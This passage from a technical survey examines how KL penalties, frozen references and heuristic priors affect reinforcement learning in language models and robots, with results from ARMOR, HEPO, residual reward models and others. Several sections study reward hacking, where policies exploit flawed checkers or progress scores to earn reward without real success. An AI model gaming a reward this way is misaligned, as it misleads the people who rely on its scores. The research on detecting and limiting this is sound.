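Two competing methods, ESPO and JustGRPO, scored below the original model at both answer lengths. On Minerva Math, a collection of algebra problems, TraFL improved on the original model at both lengths. ESPO scored slightly higher than TraFL with short answers, at about 71 per cent against 70 to 71, while TraFL scored highest with long answers, at about 76 per cent. These tests use new problems from familiar kinds of task, with the same kind of reward as in training.

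However, Ahmadi and colleagues report no comparison with the same method without its frozen reference, so their results don't show that the reference alone produced the gains. The competing methods differ in other ways. ESPO includes its own KL estimate, and both methods had trained on other programming problems. There is also no training reward to compare with the test scores.

On LiveCodeBench, another language model rated TraFL's correct solutions as more varied than the original model's for 31 per cent of problems and less varied for 19 per cent. This may simply be because TraFL produces more correct solutions in the same number of attempts, which gives different ones more chances to appear. The frozen reference alone does not explain the increase, since at the optimum the mix of correct solutions would be the same as in the original model.

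### When the penalty stabilises training and when it only delays a decline

Even with an exact reward, a KL penalty can help training find a good policy. Kaddour (2026, *Target Policy Optimization*) trained a small network to reverse sequences of two symbols, rewarding it only when the whole answer was correct. At a length of seven, GRPO made errors on 14.5 per cent of sequences with a KL penalty and 66.6 per cent without it. At a length of eight, the figures were 27.6 and 92.5 per cent. There are only 128 possible sequences of length seven, and training draws them at random, so the test contained few sequences that the network had never seen. The penalty made optimisation more reliable, but these results are weak evidence about generalisation.

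The most direct evidence against the penalty comes from ARMOR. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems with an exact reward and no penalty. Training reward rose steadily, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard competition with 30 problems, peaked at about step 140 and then fell. By then the model had gone through the training set at least four times, which is roughly when training and test scores diverged in Chen and colleagues' run.

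They then restarted training from the peak with various penalties, using the model at the peak as the frozen reference. With $\beta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy rose briefly and later fell. With $\beta = 1$, it did not fall but hardly rose. Penalising distance from the original model, as it was before any reinforcement learning, made accuracy fall quickly. The test used new problems and the same kind of reward, so the penalties that let accuracy fall failed to prevent overfitting, rather than exploitation of a bad proxy.

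Huang and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the direction of the divergence. The penalty uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, often called the reverse KL, which increases when the policy favours outputs that are unlikely under the reference model but increases little when the policy abandons likely ones.

Suppose the reference uses ten methods equally often, and the policy shifts nearly all its probability to one, leaving one in a million for each of the others. The reverse KL is then about 2.3, close to its maximum of $\log 10$, so at $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty is only 0.0023. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, is 10.1 and would keep growing as the other methods became rarer. If the favoured method is a shortcut that works mainly on training problems, the model now almost never uses nine methods that might have worked on new problems. In the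 experiments, stronger penalties sharply reduced the reverse KL but reduced the forward KL much less.

This explanation is incomplete because the optimum under the reverse KL would keep equally rewarded methods in their original proportions. The collapse must come either from training that does not reach the optimum or from shortcuts that earn more reward on the training problems. The experiments don't separate these two causes.

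Huang and colleagues replaced the penalty with examples from the frozen model. For each question, they added one of that model's correct answers to the group of attempts that GRPO compares, much as Jazbec and colleagues added attempts by the threshold rule. They also computed the size of each update from a blend of the current and frozen policies, with a weight of 0.0625 on the frozen one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The blend lets the probability of actions that the reference favours rise further in each update. If an action has probability 0.01 under the current policy and 0.5 under the reference, ordinary clipping at 20 per cent removes the incentive to raise it above 0.012. Clipping the blend raises that limit to about 0.019.

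| Model and training | AIME 2025 | AMC | General science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B at its peak | 15.2 | 69.4 | 38.3 |
| After further training with examples | 18.1 | 76.1 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-8B at its peak | 28.1 | 71.7 | 49.9 |
| After further training with examples | 34.5 | 80.4 | 56.3 |

AIME and AMC contain new competition maths problems, while GPQA is a different kind of task. The researchers chose which version of each model to report by its accuracy on AIME 2024, so the other tests are a fairer measure. With another training algorithm, the average maths score rose by 1.7 points, but the GPQA score fell by 1.8.

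Adding the examples was enough to prevent the decline in accuracy, but combining them with the blend gave the best results. The blend alone raised peak accuracy, but accuracy still fell afterwards. A frozen model can therefore be useful even where a penalty for diverging from it is not. As with the image models, however, updating the reference gave better results than keeping it fixed.

### What a penalty cannot know

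A penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not whether it moves towards better answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this for an automatic checker that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let $J$ be the share of answers the checker accepts and $K$ the KL divergence from the reference. Exact gradient ascent never lowers $J - \beta K$. If training starts at the reference, where $K = 0$, then

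$$K \le \frac{J - J_{\text{start}}}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the checker accepts 40 per cent of answers at the start. The gain in $J$ is at most 0.6, so at $\beta = 10$ the divergence is at most 0.06. Pinsker's inequality then limits any change in the rate of accepted errors to 17 percentage points. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound on the divergence rises to 6, which is too large to give a useful limit on that change.

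Even under a tight limit, errors can become more or less common. If a question has two accepted answers, one right and one wrong, swapping which one is right would not change the rewards, the penalty or the updates. An update that makes errors rarer in one case therefore makes correct answers rarer in the other, so no fixed KL penalty can guarantee an improvement in both.

The penalty can even undo progress. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and the current policy does so 90 per cent of the time. If the checker accepts both right and wrong answers, every policy earns the same reward, so the penalty alone pulls the policy back towards 60 per cent.

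Extra information about correctness can steer training towards correct answers when the reward does not. In one experiment, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* trained a small language model to replace digits by given rules, with a checker that examined only the last two digits. On new prompts, the model trained with ordinary GRPO passed the checker 99.4 per cent of the time but was fully correct only 2.2 per cent of the time. When a quarter of the accepted answers were audited for full correctness and training made the known errors less likely, the model was fully correct 95.2 per cent of the time. The test differed from training in both its prompts and its reward, which was full correctness.

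The optimum of the penalised problem also preserves the reference's faults. It keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, so, as Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out, wrong answers that the checker accepts become more common in step with correct ones. Suppose the reference gives the correct answer with probability 0.30, an accepted wrong answer with probability 0.10 and rejected answers the rest of the time:

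| Policy | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

As the penalty approaches zero, accuracy rises from 30 to 75 per cent, but the accepted error becomes two and a half times as common. One in four accepted answers is wrong at every penalty strength.

Ordinary training may not preserve these proportions, because all questions share the same network. Li and colleagues showed this with a very small transformer that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each one, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Training on a question where the checker accepts a particular wrong answer makes that answer more likely on other questions too, while training on a question where the checker rejects it makes it less likely.

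At first, about 13 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong. At one learning rate, training reduced this share in all ten runs when each question accepted a different wrong answer. When every question accepted the same wrong answer, the share rose by 60 percentage points on average. These tests used the training questions and a different reward, true accuracy, so they concern a flawed checker rather than generalisation. Training to the exact optimum of a penalised reward would have kept the share at 13 per cent in both cases, preventing both the large increase and the reduction.

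## What happens when the heuristic is poor or wrong

Hand-built rules have faults, and a penalty that keeps the learned policy close to such rules preserves many of those faults. How much harm they cause depends on the kind of fault and the form of the constraint.

### Three kinds of bad heuristic

A heuristic can be somewhat worse than the best policy everywhere without favouring bad actions over good ones. It can also be good in some situations and bad in others, like the confidence rule, which works well when the model writes in blocks and badly when it doesn't. Or it can favour the worse action nearly everywhere, perhaps because of a sign error in its formula.

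Suppose every situation has a good action that earns 1 and a bad one that earns 0. A mediocre heuristic picks the good action half the time. A patchy one picks it 90 per cent of the time in half the situations and 10 per cent of the time in the other half. A reversed one picks it 10 per cent of the time everywhere. The table gives the average reward if training finds the best policy each constraint allows. The restriction removes any action that the heuristic picks less than 20 per cent of the time.

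| Heuristic | On its own | Penalty, β = 0.5 | Penalty, β = 0.1 | Restriction | Blend, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patchy | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reversed | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.55 |

The mediocre and patchy heuristics get the same reward when used alone, and blending gives the same result with either. The stronger penalty does more harm with the patchy heuristic, because that heuristic strongly favours the bad action wherever it is wrong. The restriction does no harm with the mediocre heuristic but rules out every good action with the reversed one.

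If the penalty is weak enough, training overcomes all three faults, provided the training rewards are accurate. If the rewards are noisy, such a weak penalty also lets the policy fit the noise.

### Poor scripts that still contain good behaviour

The robot experiments by Xu and colleagues test a hard restriction around a poor prior. Their frozen network, which had learned to imitate scripted policies, turns random noise into a short sequence of movements. Reinforcement learning chooses the noise but cannot change the network, so the robot can make only movements that the network can produce. The table gives success rates in per cent and includes a rival method that adds a small learned correction to the network's actions:

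| Task | Script | Frozen network | Small correction | Steered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 56.3 | 69.8 | 84.3 | 99.8 |
| Stack a banana on a can | 26.6 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| Put an object in a closed drawer | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 80.7 |
| Place a strawberry in a bowl | 43.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 52.1 |

The frozen network almost never completed the closed-drawer task, yet steering it succeeded in four trials out of five. The network could produce the right movements but rarely did so in the right order. A prior's own success rate is therefore a poor guide to what a policy restricted to it can achieve. A similar learning algorithm with no prior never exceeded a 1.5 per cent success rate on any of the eight tasks. The small correction helped with lifting but failed on the longer tasks, and Xu and colleagues found that larger corrections made learning unstable.

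They also deliberately made the prior patchy by training it only on demonstrations with the banana in the left half of the workspace. The frozen network's success rate fell by 31 points to 39 per cent. Steering partly made up for the missing demonstrations, and the steered network's success rate fell by 23 points to 77 per cent.

The scripts still limited what steering could achieve. For the banana-stacking task, Xu and colleagues replaced the scripts with six human demonstrations, which a program expanded to 1,000. The success rate was then substantially higher, both before and after steering.

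These trials used the same simulated tasks as training, so they show easier learning but not better generalisation. A test on a real robot did involve new conditions. Camera-based policies that imitated the steered network opened a drawer in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for policies that imitated the scripts. This shows that improving on a poor script helps, but the test did not include an unconstrained policy for comparison.

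### Combining policies by confidence

In *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of combining a good policy with a deliberately damaged prior. They trained a policy for simulated robots by imitation and froze it. They then changed the goal, for example from speed to saving energy, and trained a second network to suggest actions for the new goal. They call this network the prior, although it is learned rather than built by hand.

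One way to combine the two is to average their actions. The other multiplies their probabilities, with a weight $\alpha$ on the frozen policy. If the frozen policy's action has mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and the prior's has mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, the combined mean is

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha\,\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_1/\sigma_1^2}{\alpha/\sigma_0^2 + (1-\alpha)/\sigma_1^2}.$$

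Weighting by confidence protects against a bad prior only if the prior has a wide distribution. Suppose the frozen policy's action has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the bad prior's has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the combined action is 0.98, whereas the plain average is 0. If the bad prior's standard deviation were also 0.1, the combined action would be 0. Hossain and colleagues show that this weighting gives the same action as maximising the prior's log-probability with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$ for leaving the frozen policy.

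The tests with an undamaged prior covered four sets of robot data with three goals each. Combining the policies beat the frozen policy in four of the 12 cases, tied in five and did worse in three. The gains were between 55 and 144 points, while the losses were 291, 878 and 2,030. All three losses occurred when the goal was speed, where the frozen policy was already close to its maximum. These figures use the best combination for each case, chosen after seeing the results, which favours the combinations.

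The next table gives the average return with damaged priors. The frozen policy alone scored 1,411.

| Prior | Prior alone | Plain average | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |
| Noise added to its parameters | 194 | 362 | 640 |
| Random | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |

As predicted, the plain average passed on the prior's errors, and weighting by confidence did better every time. Hossain and colleagues call this graceful degradation. The term fits the random prior, which did no harm, but with the noisy prior the combined policy's return was less than half the frozen policy's. The random network probably assigned low confidence to every action, while the noisy one could assign high confidence to wrong actions. A slightly broken heuristic may therefore do more harm than an obviously useless one.

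Even a small weight on the prior sometimes made the policy worse. On data that included expert behaviour, the combined policy did worse than the frozen one in at least eight of nine cases at every weight, and in all nine when the prior's weight was 0.1. When a walking robot's goal was speed, the frozen policy scored 4,920, while the combined policies fell over early and scored between 62 and 399. These scores use the simulator's original reward rather than the new goal, but falling over is bad for both. The shrinkage formula's guarantee that a small enough weight helps a little does not apply here, because reward drops suddenly when a robot falls over.

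The frozen policy also has to be competent. In two maze tasks it never reached the goal, and neither did any combination.

Hossain and colleagues ran new episodes in the same simulators that supplied the data, and used no reinforcement learning at the combining stage. Their results show how much a bad prior can damage a policy, but do not measure a generalisation gap.

### Removing the guidance or making it random

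A heuristic might help only because it disturbs the policy and makes it try new things. Li, Cheng and Han (2026) tested this in *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* by replacing the heuristic with random guidance of the same strength. The policy orders stock for a firm with two suppliers. Regular orders take four periods to arrive, while express orders arrive at once but cost more. Running out is very expensive, at 495 per missing unit per period.

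Their method trains two policies. The first places the orders during training, and the second learns from the results and is the one they evaluate. The heuristic guides only the first. In a sample of situations, a program simulates the next 1,000 periods for many possible first orders and favours those with the lowest cost. The second policy gives the first policy's choices more weight where they look better than its own and less where they look worse, which can reduce the effect of bad guidance.

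Random guidance led to higher final costs than the real heuristic in 32 of 40 matched runs, compared with about 20 expected if the direction of the guidance made no difference. Removing the guidance also raised costs in most settings. In the simpler of the two simulated environments, good runs ended with average costs between about 20 and 50 per period, but costs exceeded 1,010 in three runs without guidance, one with random guidance and none with the real heuristic. Random guidance may have prevented some of these failures by adding variety, though there are too few runs to be sure.

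The simulations rebuild this heuristic as the policy improves, so it is not a fixed prior. Li and colleagues also evaluated the policies in the simulated environments used for training. The experiment shows that informative guidance made learning easier and more reliable, but not that it improved generalisation.

### When the heuristic is a reward

A heuristic reward can go wrong in the same three ways. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) studied heuristic rewards on 29 simulated robot tasks. Each task has a task reward $J$, such as success or distance travelled, and a heuristic reward $H$ with extra terms, such as a bonus for staying upright.

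Potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, did no better than training on the task reward alone. Both did worse than training on the heuristic reward alone. The heuristic-guided method of Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan did better than the task reward alone, but not better than the heuristic reward alone. Lee and colleagues argue that a guarantee about the best policy does not help if training never gets near that policy. The task reward often showed only success or failure, which gives training little information to learn from.

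Their way of applying shaping may also have removed much of the guidance. They used the heuristic reward as the guess $h(s)$ of how promising a state is. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 0.5 for each step it stays upright. With a discount of 0.99, shaping turns this into $0.99 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.005$ per step, so the incentive to stay upright almost disappears.

Their own method, HEPO, requires the learned policy to earn at least as much task reward as a policy $\pi_H$ trained only on the heuristic reward:

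$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H).$$

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The main policy and the heuristic policy each make half of the attempts.
2. The heuristic policy learns from the heuristic reward $h$, and the main policy learns from $(1+\alpha)r + h$, where $r$ is the task reward. Both learn from all the attempts, with a correction for those that the other policy made.
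3. The program estimates how much more task reward the main policy earns than the heuristic policy, and subtracts a small multiple of this difference from $\alpha$, without letting $\alpha$ fall below zero.

The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero. If the main policy falls behind on the task, $\alpha$ rises and the task reward counts for more. Once the main policy is ahead, $\alpha$ falls and the heuristic reward regains influence.

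With perfect training, this constraint would be unnecessary. If $\pi$ maximises $J + H$ and $\pi_H$ maximises $H$, then

$$J(\pi) + H(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H) + H(\pi_H) \quad \text{and} \quad H(\pi_H) \ge H(\pi),$$

and adding these gives $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$. HEPO's constraint can therefore make a difference only when training falls short of the best policy. In other words, it makes optimisation more reliable.

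With the benchmarks' carefully designed heuristic rewards, HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of beating the heuristic reward alone. Lee and colleagues then asked 12 graduate students to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the runs, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is standard training with the experts' heuristic reward:

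| Training method | Score with the students' heuristics |
|---|---|
| Heuristic reward only | 0.44 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0.00 |
| HEPO | 0.94 |

HEPO did clearly better than the heuristic reward alone for nine of the 12 students' rewards. Some of these rewards gave the right terms the wrong weights. Two had the wrong sign on the distance to the cabinet and so rewarded the arm for moving away from it. HEPO still did better with better heuristics, and its scores had a correlation of 0.9 with those of the heuristic reward alone. This is expected of a method that only has to match the heuristic policy, because a bad heuristic policy is easy to match.

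Lee and colleagues measured task reward in the simulated tasks the policies trained on, so these results show easier learning, not better generalisation.

Shaping can work much better when the heuristic measures progress. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o divided robot tasks into stages and wrote a function that scores the robot's progress. With this function as the potential, training reached nearly 100 per cent success on some tasks where the rival methods stayed below 15 per cent. With the progress score used directly as the reward, success rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

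A progress score can be misleading. A robot that stops just short of finishing, with a score of 0.9, could collect a reward of 0.9 at every step for the rest of the episode. Under shaping with a discount of 0.99, it would instead lose 0.009 per step. Shaping preserves the best policy, which is valuable when a policy could exploit the heuristic, but it does not guarantee fast learning.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well policies transfer to new tasks. For example, they trained a policy to open a tap and tested it on closing a drawer and pressing a button. Their method lost less performance than the others, but most of that advantage disappeared when they removed the short description of the current stage, such as "grasp object", from the policy's inputs. The better transfer therefore seems to come more from the description than from the shaped reward.

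### Making use of a reversed heuristic

A heuristic that is always wrong contains as much information as one that is always right, but the program has to discover that it is reversed. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, give an example. Their robots learn from preferences: a teacher, usually a program, compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The reward is a hand-built guess plus a learned correction,

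$$\hat r(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big),$$

and training adjusts the correction $r'$ until the total reward agrees with the preferences.

Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the guess on a task where a robot arm presses a button. A policy trained on the reversed guess alone could not learn the task, but one trained with the correction as well reached 100 per cent success. The correction receives the guess as an input, so it can learn that low values of the guess go with better behaviour. The method also worked when the guess was random.

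The correction cannot fix every error in the guess, because it always lies between −1 and 1, while the guess is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. It can change the ranking of two situations only if their guesses differ by less than two standard deviations. The correction also needs reliable preferences. Even with a sensible guess, the success rate was 98.8 per cent when 10 per cent of the preferences were wrong, but 46.0 per cent when 15 per cent were wrong. A method without the guess had success rates of 16.0 and 2.3 per cent at the same two error levels.

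The tests with reversed and random heuristics used the same simulated task as training, so they show that learning can succeed despite a bad heuristic. Cao and colleagues also moved policies from simulation to a real arm without further training. On a task that involved picking up a block, their method succeeded in 95 per cent of trials, while the method without a heuristic never succeeded. The real arm was a new setting, but the heuristic was sensible, and their method had also learned the task much faster in simulation. The real-robot results therefore show that the benefit of easier learning carried over to the real arm.

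Giving the policy the heuristic's choice as an input and dropping the penalty can make an action prior just as flexible. The policy could then learn to do the opposite of that choice, but nothing would keep it close to the heuristic when the heuristic is right.

### Relaxing the constraint, or choosing among several

The simplest remedy for a mediocre heuristic is to relax the constraint as more data comes in. In the bakery example, the best weight on a rule that is off by four loaves falls from 0.2 with ten days of records to 0.02 with a hundred. But relaxing the constraint also removes the protection it gives the policy, which is a mistake if training rewards are still a poor guide to new cases.

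The schedule for relaxing the penalty should depend on the number of different training cases rather than the number of training steps. Relaxing the penalty during repeated passes through the same cases would only make them easier to memorise.

A hard restriction needs extra care. If the policy can choose only from the heuristic's top five options, it never tries the sixth during training. The designer can find out whether a wider set would help only by widening it and accepting some bad attempts.

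A designer who is unsure which constraint is right can supply several. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes a set of constraints that might speed up learning and chooses among them with an "upper confidence with elimination" rule. Rules of this kind generally add a bonus to each candidate's average reward and pick the candidate with the highest total. The bonus is larger for candidates that have had fewer tries. A common form is $\sqrt{2\log t/n}$, where $t$ is the total number of tries and $n$ is the number for that candidate. Suppose constraint A has averaged 0.60 over 60 tries and constraint B 0.50 over 40. Their totals are 0.99 and 0.98, so A gets the next try, but B soon gets another because A's bonus shrinks. Elimination removes candidates that are clearly worse, so the program stops trying them.

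Constraint sampling learned good policies substantially faster than the alternatives, but that result concerns training, not new cases. Its main drawback is that the program uses some of its attempts on bad candidates. If every candidate is wrong, the program can only choose the least harmful, so it makes sense to include "no constraint" as an option. But if the program selects by training reward, it will tend to end up choosing that option, because a freely trained policy can always match a constrained one on the training cases. So although constraint sampling works well for finding a constraint that speeds up learning, it is a poor way to find one that improves generalisation.

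### Reading a sweep of constraint strength

To choose a constraint for generalisation, researchers need validation cases, which they keep out of training and use to compare settings. They train a policy at each of several strengths and pick the one that earns the most reward on the validation cases. The table gives invented results for three situations, with training reward first and validation reward second:

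| Penalty strength β | Good heuristic | Bad heuristic | Good heuristic, hard to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| 0.03 | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.68 / 0.67 |
| Heuristic alone | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.60 |

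With the good heuristic, raising the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers training reward by 0.09 but narrows the gap between training and validation reward by 0.16, so validation reward rises by 0.07. This pattern would support the claim that staying close to the heuristic improves generalisation. Raising $\beta$ beyond 0.1 lowers training reward by more than it narrows the gap, so validation reward falls.

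With the bad heuristic, the gap between training and validation reward also shrinks, from 0.20 to 0.09 at $\beta = 0.1$, but training reward falls by 0.23. Validation reward falls with each increase in $\beta$, so it is best to use no penalty. Choosing the policy with the smallest gap would mean using the heuristic alone, which has the lowest validation reward in the column.

In the last column, training and validation reward rise together up to $\beta = 0.03$, and the gap between them stays at 0.02. The penalty has made the task easier to learn, and distinguishing this from better generalisation requires recording both rewards.

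With 500 validation cases, a score of 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.019, so the sweep cannot reliably distinguish 0.76 from 0.77. Choosing the policy with the highest of six scores also favours policies that scored well by chance. If the six policies were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would overstate that policy's performance by about 0.024 on average. A fair estimate requires a third set of cases that was not used to choose the policy.

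The sweep needs a separate training run for each strength, and several if results vary between seeds. The validation cases also can't be used for training. Hossain and colleagues propose a less demanding rule, which sets a limit on the KL divergence from the frozen policy and chooses a weight that meets it. The rule usually chose a weight close to the best one, but the divergence alone isn't enough to tell whether a prior is good or bad.

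A single strength is also a compromise when the heuristic works well in some cases and poorly in others. In Hossain and colleagues' data for a hopping robot, giving the prior a weight of 0.9 raised the score by 1,093 points when the goal was efficiency and lowered it by 1,359 when the goal was speed. Averaging over the goals would hide both effects, so it helps to break validation reward down by type of case. The adaptive λ for blended controllers can vary the strength, but it responds to prediction errors rather than validation reward.

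Validation cases should resemble those the policy will face in use. When Xu and colleagues trained camera-based policies to imitate their steered network, they varied how much control the steered network kept while they collected training data. Its share fell gradually from 100 per cent to a final level:

| Final share of control | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65.0% |
| 20% | 75.0% |
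| 40% | 63.3% |
| 100% | 55.0% |

Success in simulation was similar at every level, so only tests under the new conditions showed that 20 per cent was best. This was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, though, and the steered network was a good guide.
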